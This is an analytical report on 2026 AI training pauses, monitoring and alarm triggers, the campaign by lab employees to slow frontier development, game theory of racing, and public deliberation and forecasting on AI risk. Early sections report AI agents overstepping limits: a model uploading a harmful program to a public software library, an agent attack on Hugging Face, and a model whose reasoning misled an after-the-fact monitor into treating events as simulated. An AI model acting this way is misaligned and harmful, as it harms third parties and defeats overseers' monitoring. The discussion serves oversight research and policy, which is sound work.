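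Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says that people carry it out and that a fully autonomous shutdown is still a goal. Even so, the rule already specifies that the activity stops if the teams are unsure or disagree. A committee that needs a majority to halt something would let it continue in those cases.

If damage doubles daily, an hour's delay adds only about 0.03 units in the illustration, so a quick check for obvious mistakes is well worth the time. But even an hour can be too long. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful program to a public software library. The library's security system removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic's new monitor for its own cybersecurity tests therefore acts before any human does, blocking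 the suspicious action, ending the task and alerting someone.

Speed and group judgment can be combined because they are needed at different times. A group can set the trigger for a pause in advance, when it has time to argue about what counts as dangerous and to consult people who don't work on the model. A single officer or a program can then apply the trigger, since little is left to decide. A group can review the evidence while the system is off. Centralized control is then limited to the temporary stop, where a committee's delay would do the most harm.

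### False alarms

In practice, far fewer than half of all alarms may be real. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, and a closer review by Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic made the first stage broad on purpose, and nobody would use it to decide when to stop work, but its results give an idea of how much harmless activity can look suspicious.

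If only one alarm in a hundred is real and the other numbers in the illustration stay the same, the expected loss per alarm is 1.46 for stopping first, 1.03 for waiting for five judges, and 1 for ignoring every alarm. Stopping first is better than waiting only if more than about 4% of alarms are real.

The obvious remedy is to examine suspicious cases more closely before pausing anything, much as Wald's inspector keeps observing when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI does this with simple detectors that check everything a model writes and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

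People can also get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes rejected valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. The temptation to dismiss alerts may be stronger under OpenAI's rule, because a research team that clears an alert can continue its own experiment. Requiring a conclusive finding helps only if someone outside the team later checks a sample of the alerts it cleared.

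The conflict of interest is clearer in another monitor that OpenAI describes, which pauses a session and asks the user to review it. The user can continue if the alarm seems false. This is convenient and probably good enough for minor problems, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished.

### Badly chosen triggers

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, UK AISI also wasn't monitoring its test as it ran, and its security staff were doing general monitoring when they noticed unusual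 data leaving the test system.

A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it watches. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the July incidents, the new live blockers reliably caught the behaviour. But a type of monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Adding more monitors of that type would help about as little as adding reviewers who all read the same misleading report. It is harder for a model's reasoning to defeat a trigger based on the agent's actions, such as contacting a system outside the test.

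Even a good list of triggers covers only dangers that somebody thought of. To catch others, a lab could let any member of staff call a temporary stop for a reason that isn't on the list, subject to the same review. The lab would be deliberately accepting the unilateralist's curse, since one person's mistake would be enough to stop a harmless test. More frequent stops would be intolerable for a product launch but might be acceptable for a risky experiment that can restart the next morning.

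### Pressure to resume

A pause protects nobody if the company ends it before understanding the problem, as OpenAI did when it restarted after the outage of 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the later training pause. She argued that what matters is whether companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which no fixed delay guarantees. According to Axios, there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time, and market pressure discourages them from doing so. Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings.

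Conditions for restarting are easier to set before the pressure starts. In April 2026, months before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt its system for checking them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed and passed a new review. The freeze did not prevent the later incidents, and Anthropic admits that some flawed environments still got through. But teams knew what they had to show before they could resume, which a pause of two or three weeks does not guarantee by itself.

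An outside reviewer could judge whether a company has met such conditions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These investigations could cover what the OpenAI review left out, such as how well the company's safeguards worked. But they would take time, and making all work wait for them to finish could make a pause far more disruptive. Letting low-risk work restart first, as both companies did, seems a reasonable compromise.

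A company can withdraw a rule it set for itself. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that slowing down should be predictable and verifiable across the leading companies. A company that stays paused alone risks losing customers to its rivals. By the time of the pauses, more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

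## The 2026 campaign to slow AI development: agreement among rivals

The employees' open letter was part of a campaign that began before the summer's incidents. Anthropic first proposed that all leading developers slow down together. Within six months, it had delayed one of its own training runs while its rivals carried on.

### From a joint pause to a six-week delay

On 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might soon be capable of recursive self-improvement, with AI systems designing and building their own successors. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but it did not offer to pause alone. In a passage quoted by Dawn, it argued that one lab's pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. According to Quartz (2026), a real slowdown would require several well-resourced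 labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

In July, employees of rival companies made a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day. It later had 1,386, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

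In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Under his three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what other companies did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

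The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a legal speed limit. After training a significantly better model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version. It had also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

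### What the signatures show

If 1,135 independent judges each had a 55% chance of being right, a majority of them would be right more than 99.9% of the time. This result doesn't apply to the letter, even though its signatories know the technology better than almost anyone, because nobody could sign against it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who found 1,095 signatures among about 26,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or 4%. The other 96% include people who disagreed, feared for their careers or never saw the letter, in unknown proportions.

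The signatories also agreed on less than the headlines suggested. The letter asks for tools to slow AI development, and people could sign it even if they thought it would be a mistake to use them now. This wording probably won many signatures, but readers cannot tell from the total how many employees want a slowdown.

The signatories also did not judge independently. Many work with the same colleagues and see the same internal results, and they signed publicly, some of them below their own chief executive's name. By Trask's count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. This is probably because worried people choose to work at Anthropic, or because the company's support for the letter makes signing easier there. Anthropic's staff are unlikely to know five times as much about the danger as Google's.

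Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such dependence matters. If the average correlation between two people's opinions is *ρ*, then *n* opinions measure the average view only as precisely as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,134 signatures would be equivalent to about 10 independent opinions, and with 0.01, about 92. Nobody has measured the actual correlation. The formula also overstates these numbers, because it leaves out any error that all the signatories share.

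Ten well-informed opinions are still useful evidence, especially when they go against the interests of the people who hold them. Most signatories work for companies that profit from fast progress, and many presumably own shares. A signature is evidence of danger to the extent that people are more likely to sign when the danger is real. Suppose 10% of staff at a company that encourages signing would sign if the danger were real, and 8% if it were not. At a company that doesn't encourage signing, suppose the figures are 2% and 0.5%. One signature from the first company would multiply the odds of real danger by 1.25, and one from the second by 4. So each name on Google's shorter list may be stronger evidence than each name on a longer one.

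The senior scientists' names may be even more informative. Those at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta see unpublished results that their counterparts at the other companies do not, so their agreement draws on partly separate evidence. Outsiders could easily learn more from a few of these names than from the next thousand.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed for a different reason, to help establish common knowledge that AI companies may need ways to coordinate. That purpose doesn't require the signatories to have judged independently, and signing in public helps because it shows each company's staff that people at rival companies share their concern.

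### When judges want different things

Jury theorems assume that the judges share a goal, but rival companies share one only in part. Suppose five companies vote on whether a sixth may release a model that is in fact safe. Each would recognise this 80% of the time, but half the time it votes against its competitor out of commercial interest, regardless of the evidence. The majority then blocks the safe model 68% of the time. If all five voted on the evidence alone, it would do so only 6% of the time.

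Slowing down together is difficult even for companies that agree on all the facts. According to the letter, the reason is competitive pressure, which discourages each company and country from slowing alone. This problem is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

An example with invented numbers shows how the dilemma works. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both make the same choice, the market is worth 10 to each. If only one races, it gets 16 and the other gets 4. Racing can also cause a disaster, with a probability of 15% if one company races and 20% if both do. The second racer adds little risk because one is enough to cause a disaster. A disaster would cost each company 20. The payoffs, minus the expected loss from a disaster, are as follows.

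| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 13 |
| **A races** | A gets 13, B gets 1 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B slows down, A gets 13 by racing and 10 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 6, although both would prefer the 10 they would each get by slowing down together.

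Better collective judgment would not give either company a reason to slow down, because the table already assumes that both know the risks exactly. Trust would not help either, because a company that was certain its rival would slow down would still gain 3 by racing.

Judgment can help if the companies have the numbers wrong. For example, they might learn that each would lose 60 in a disaster instead of 20.

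| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets −5, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −5 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

Economists call this an assurance game. Each company now wants to slow down if the other does, and to race if the other races. With these numbers, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Coordinating a slowdown is harder with more rivals, as it was with the groups that had replicated GPT-2, because every one of them has to hold back.

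It is hard to tell which of the two games the AI companies are playing, and they may not all be playing the same one, since a company that expects to lose little from a disaster still faces the first table. Public support from chief executives doesn't settle the question, because in both tables each company gains when its rival slows down, and so has a reason to praise a slowdown even if it doesn't plan to slow down itself.

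### Inspections and penalties

In the assurance game, even imperfect inspections can be enough to persuade a company to slow down. Suppose A thinks B is 40% likely to be slowing down, which is too low for A to do the same. An inspector always confirms a genuine slowdown, but is also fooled by 30% of companies that race in secret. If the inspector reports that B has slowed down, A should raise its estimate to 69% and slow down.

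In the prisoner's dilemma, an inspection that finds racing has to lead to a penalty. A penalty of more than 3 removes the gain from racing against a rival that has slowed down, and one of more than 5 makes slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the secret racers, the penalties have to be twice as large.

Companies could also punish each other without a government, by going back to racing whenever they catch a rival cheating. In the first table, a cheater would gain 3 in each round until its rival noticed and lose 4 in every round after that. If the rival notices after one round, a cheater can expect to lose more than it gains as long as the race is at least 43% likely to continue from each round to the next. If noticing takes three rounds, that figure rises to 75%. Quartz reports that Anthropic worries that whoever continues while others pause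 "could inherit the lead". If a short period of secret racing can win the race for good, retaliation would come too late to prevent that.

Secret training runs will be difficult to detect quickly, since Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the supply of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC dominates that supply, which should make monitoring somewhat easier. Evaluators inside the companies could notice a hidden training run that outsiders would miss, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

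Inspectors would also need something definite to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit as one measure among several, but warn that companies could game it. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably score badly on ordinary text while losing little of its ability.

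### China and the leading companies

The most common objection is that a slowdown would help China. Goldstein points out that Anthropic did not mention China in its June discussion of a pause, and doubts that China would take part in one. Amodei writes in his November essay that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, an American slowdown could do nothing except use up that lead.

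But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Amodei's own reply, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

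These replies work for a slowdown of months, but not for one of many years. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take much longer and therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate that agreement. Their disagreement about China is largely about how long safety research needs, which nobody knows.

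Another objection is that a slowdown protects the companies already in front. Anthropic published its June proposal the same week it filed for a share offering, days after investors valued it at $965 billion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which weakens that suspicion, but the delay may not have hurt the company much. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). But some people who signed the July letter work for companies, including Meta, that a freeze would leave behind the leaders. The leaders may still be right about the danger, but their self-interest is a good reason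 not to let them write the rules.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law treats rivals who make rules together similarly. Cartel members face the same choices as the companies in the first table. They would all profit if everyone held back output, but each is tempted to cheat. The law deliberately keeps them in that dilemma because customers benefit when a cartel collapses. An agreement to slow AI development is different only if racing harms the public more than it helps, and the companies are poorly placed to judge that.

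People inside the companies also expect legal obstacles. In his September essay, Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July letter but warned, in a comment quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust and other issues.

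Regulators could tell companies which test results and incident reports they may share, and Congress could set any limit on the speed of AI development. A legal limit doesn't require competitors to agree, and it carries the penalty needed to deter defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What one company's pause achieves

The world has to deal with a dangerous capability as soon as one company develops it. If the leading company pauses and nobody follows, it can delay that moment by at most its lead over the next company. A six-week pause by a company two weeks ahead gains two weeks at most, and a pause by a company in second place may gain nothing.

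The gain can be much smaller still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran Anthropic's delay through its computer model of AI progress. Lifland reports that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only 2 to 3 days later, so each week of delay postponed them by 8 to 12 hours. The estimate assumes that only the pretraining run stops and that other research and development continues, so researchers can keep improving their methods and the run presumably starts later but from a better position. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Nobody can check the figure, because nobody will see what would have happened without the delay.

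The same model gives larger effects for waiting periods, which apply to each new AI model instead of just once. Lifland reports these median delays with high uncertainty.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

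The first row assumes that the 14-day rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid automation, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The second row assumes, generously in Lifland's view, that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay a later milestone, superintelligence, by 37 days. They say the delays are small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Their results fit Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because they also used the AI Futures Project's model. None of these delays is close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

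However, Anthropic's delay was not mainly meant to postpone dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of the next model's weights, which would be valuable even if the model's arrival date did not change. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

The delay could also influence other companies. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which rivals copy responsible practices because job candidates and customers ask about them. In the assurance game, a visible sacrifice by one company could raise a rival's confidence above 50% and persuade it to slow down too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would only give the rival a chance to race alone. If another leading company now delayed its next training run without an incident to force it, that would be better evidence that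 the companies are in an assurance game than more signatures would be.

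## Asking the public about AI risk: polls, deliberative assemblies and forecasts

Most of the people campaigning to slow AI development work for AI companies or study them. Everyone else would also be affected by a dangerous release or a needless pause, and several organisations have started asking for their views. Whether those views could make release decisions more accurate depends on the question and on how much people know about it.

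### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a weekend of online discussions about how AI chatbots should treat their users. They used deliberative polling, in which organisers survey people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again.

The polling firm YouGov first interviewed about 4,000 people in each of Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, all from panels that people volunteer to join. A third of them were interested in the forum, and 1,545 took part. Another 1,108 interested people formed a control group, which answered both surveys without joining the discussions.

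*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the participants as highly representative, but only 9% of the people first interviewed took part. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, but such weighting can't correct for participants being unusually willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group helps because its members were willing too, but the two groups didn't fully match. Before the event, German participants were already less tolerant of romantic relationships with chatbots than the German control group (3.8 against 4.8 out of 10).

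Participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They then met in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members to talk and helped each group write questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

Some opinions changed considerably. Support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell from 44% to 34% in the United States and from 34% to 25% in Germany. Chang and colleagues compared the participants' changes with the control group's for 36 proposals in each of four countries. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 144 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about seven. So the forum changed some opinions, but it had no clear effect on most proposals.

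Participants also learned a little. The share of American participants who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes things up rose from 34% to 50%, and in Brazil the share rose from 25% to 33%. The briefing materials contained the answer. People can say how they want a chatbot to treat them without knowing this, but they would need to know far more to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

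### Who acts on the results

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum guided the company's notices about data use, its approach to chatbots' memory and its choice of a more neutral default for AI agents. It gives no example of a plan that Meta dropped because participants disliked it. Meta also describes an overwhelming consensus for letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it. The surveys support this, with 74–84% in favour after the discussions, but the result also suited Meta, which wanted to personalise its products.

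Meta held another forum in 2024 with about 1,000 people from five countries, including India and Nigeria. Afterwards it promised to disclose more about how it used the results, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks but were more open to it after considering a requirement that users approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists similar findings but does not name any product that changed as a result.

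All these forums were advisory, and the 2023 one did not ask whether Meta should release a model at all. Release decisions therefore remain under centralized control, though the company may know more about what its users want.

Other organisers have recruited more carefully. The EPFL AI Center, a research centre in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. The centre says the government's statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Forty residents then agreed on 20 proposals, according to its *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Forty people can discuss a problem properly, but they are too few to measure public opinion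 accurately. Even if everyone selected took part, the share holding a given view could easily differ from the population's by 15 percentage points.

### A poll on the pace of AI

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 2,140 US adults from a randomly sampled panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

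This is better evidence than Meta's forum of what Americans currently think, but it doesn't show what they would think after a weekend of reading and argument. Discussion might not make them more worried. In Meta's forum, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54%. (People can consistently believe both that AI does good and that it is developing too fast.)

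The result also depends somewhat on the wording and on who answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same majority in February, 63%, but 16% chose "not sure". Only 19% thought the pace was about right, and 2% thought it was too slow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Concern about the pace is widespread, but the exact size of the majority shouldn't carry much weight.

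A bigger poll would measure public opinion more precisely but, like a bigger user trial of GPT-4o, would not show whether the majority is right.

### Facts and acceptable risk

"Too fast" combines a belief about how dangerous AI is with a view about how much danger is acceptable. Suppose two people agree that a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. One thinks the disaster would be 20 times as bad as the benefit of a safe release is good, and the other thinks it would be 100 times as bad. If *k* is this ratio, releasing the model does more good than harm on average only if the probability of disaster is below

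$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

The two people agree on the facts, but the first, with a limit of 4.8%, should favour release, and the second, with a limit of about 1%, should oppose it.

A jury theorem applies directly to factual questions, such as whether a model can help a beginner break into a power company's computers. These questions have correct answers, which people may be better or worse than chance at finding. The theorem applies to the choice of *k* only if one value of *k* is correct. Some philosophers believe that moral questions have correct answers. Even if they are right, nobody could check a voter's past record on such questions, and people raised in the same culture would probably share many errors.

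When people disagree about the highest acceptable risk because their values differ, and there is no correct answer for a vote to find, voting is still a reasonable way to reach a compromise. If each person prefers limits closer to their own, the middle person's limit beats any other in a majority vote.

Another argument for involving the public doesn't depend on how accurate its judgments are. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* bases deliberative democracy on the idea that people affected by a policy should have a say in it. A patient can refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows more about surgery. If people exposed to AI risks have a similar right, a company can't override it by showing that its own experts have better judgment. People outside the United States would also have this right, though American polls and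 laws leave them out.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge. An assembly could set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether officials had respected them. This fits well with deciding before an emergency what would trigger a pause.

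In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), political scientist Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to set the pace of frontier development. They think companies and countries are in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it trusted the others to do so. They argue that evaluators hired by the companies could not create that trust because a rival government would not believe them. An assembly might be more credible. But if some companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would gain by continuing even if the others slowed down, a government would have to enforce the assembly's limit.

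### How well people forecast AI

Forecasts are one of the few ways to measure competence on factual questions about AI, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including experts in fields such as AI and nuclear policy, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

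Both groups badly underestimated how well AI would perform. The following table gives the probability they assigned to the results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
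| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Members of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical tournament participant, which is roughly the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%.

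That is a serious problem for using a public vote to settle factual questions about AI, but the professionals' record doesn't justify much deference either. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Their accuracy also had no clear connection to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was, so identifying the most accurate short-term forecasters would not show whose estimate of the long-term danger to trust.

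### Why averaging did not fix the underestimate

The median tournament forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves errors that everyone shares.

Say that forecasters predict a model's score on a test. On average they are off by *b* points, and their individual predictions vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ. If those individual variations are independent, the typical (root-mean-square) error of an average of *n* forecasts is

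$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Only the second term shrinks as more people join. If the model will score 70 and forecasters expect 50 on average, *b* is −20. With σ equal to 15, the results are as follows.

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error, no shared bias | Typical error, shared underestimate of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 20.1 |

In 2022 forecasters had all seen the same modest AI systems and the same past rates of progress, so most of them were wrong in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts could not cancel out the shared error.

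New information can reduce an error that forecasters share, which is a good reason to ask them again. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public a question from the previous summer (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Earlier claims of this kind were less convincing because they relied on questions whose outcomes were already known, and those answers can leak into the AI's information (*AI forecasting in 2026*).

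Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by asking about future events. In its summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so adding hundreds of weaker forecasters made the team much worse.

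Metaculus can identify the best bots because it scores them on many questions. In the spring contest, it chose the top ten from a leaderboard based on separate questions that only bots answered (*FutureEval Spring Results*). There are too few AI release decisions to identify the best forecasters this way, so relying on a larger group may be safer.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Landemore has also argued that including everyone makes political decisions more accurate. Part of the argument rests on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, which people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability".

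The theorem is about searching for a solution rather than voting. Every possible solution *x* has a value *V*(*x*) that all the problem solvers agree on. A solver who starts from *x* either stays there or moves to a solution that is at least as good. No solver finds the best solution from every starting point, but someone in the population can improve on any solution short of the best. Group members take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none of them can improve the solution further.

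In a simple example, four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ana can turn either of the two worst into the best but can't improve the one worth 3. Ben can improve only the one worth 3, which he turns into the best. If they are equally likely to start from each solution, Ana averages 3.75 points alone and Ben 2.75. Together they always reach 4, whereas two people who think exactly like Ana still average 3.75 because both get stuck on the solution worth 3.

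Hong and Page proved that, under their conditions, a random group of a suitable size will beat a group of the same size containing the best individuals, if the pool of candidates is large enough. In such a pool, the best individuals are all the same type of solver. A sufficiently large random group, however, will almost certainly include someone who can help wherever the others get stuck.

Landemore extended this result to democracy in the book *Democratic Reason*. If diversity matters more than ability, and larger groups are more diverse, the simplest way to get enough diversity is to include everyone.

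The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial. Its assumptions practically guarantee that the random group finds the best solution and that copies of one person sometimes don't. Thompson also found a mistake in the mathematics, which an extra assumption can repair, and argued that their computer simulations showed the benefit of randomness, not diversity.

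The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation results. But that same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the problem. Diverse groups do well when solutions vary almost at random, because skill at one part of the problem then helps little with the rest. If the problem has more structure, skill carries over, and a group of the best individuals can outperform a diverse one.

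*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) renewed the criticism of the theorem, particularly of Landemore's use of it. Romaniega argues that ability plays a crucial role in both of Hong and Page's theorems, as it does in Condorcet's, so none of them shows that having more people can replace ability.

The critics seem right that the theorem doesn't justify democracy. It assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, but voters, committees and forecasting bots sometimes do. It also assumes that everyone recognises an improvement, while people arguing about a frontier model often can't agree on whether a proposed safeguard is one. The theorem still supports the more modest claim that a company whose safety researchers all trained in similar places and use similar methods may gain more from one competent outsider with a different method than from another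 excellent colleague. That is a reason to choose panel members for how they work, but it doesn't justify asking everybody.

### When discussion helps a crowd

The results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether people should talk before they answer. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate facts about Switzerland such as its population density and the number of murders. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the condition.

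The students' first guesses contained shared errors. The median guess for population density was 130 people per square kilometre, but the true figure was 184. When students could see each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become reliably more accurate.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that social influence can make a crowd's estimates more accurate. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the individual ones. Averaging the answers of four groups, or 20 people, gave a more accurate estimate than averaging the independent guesses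 of thousands.

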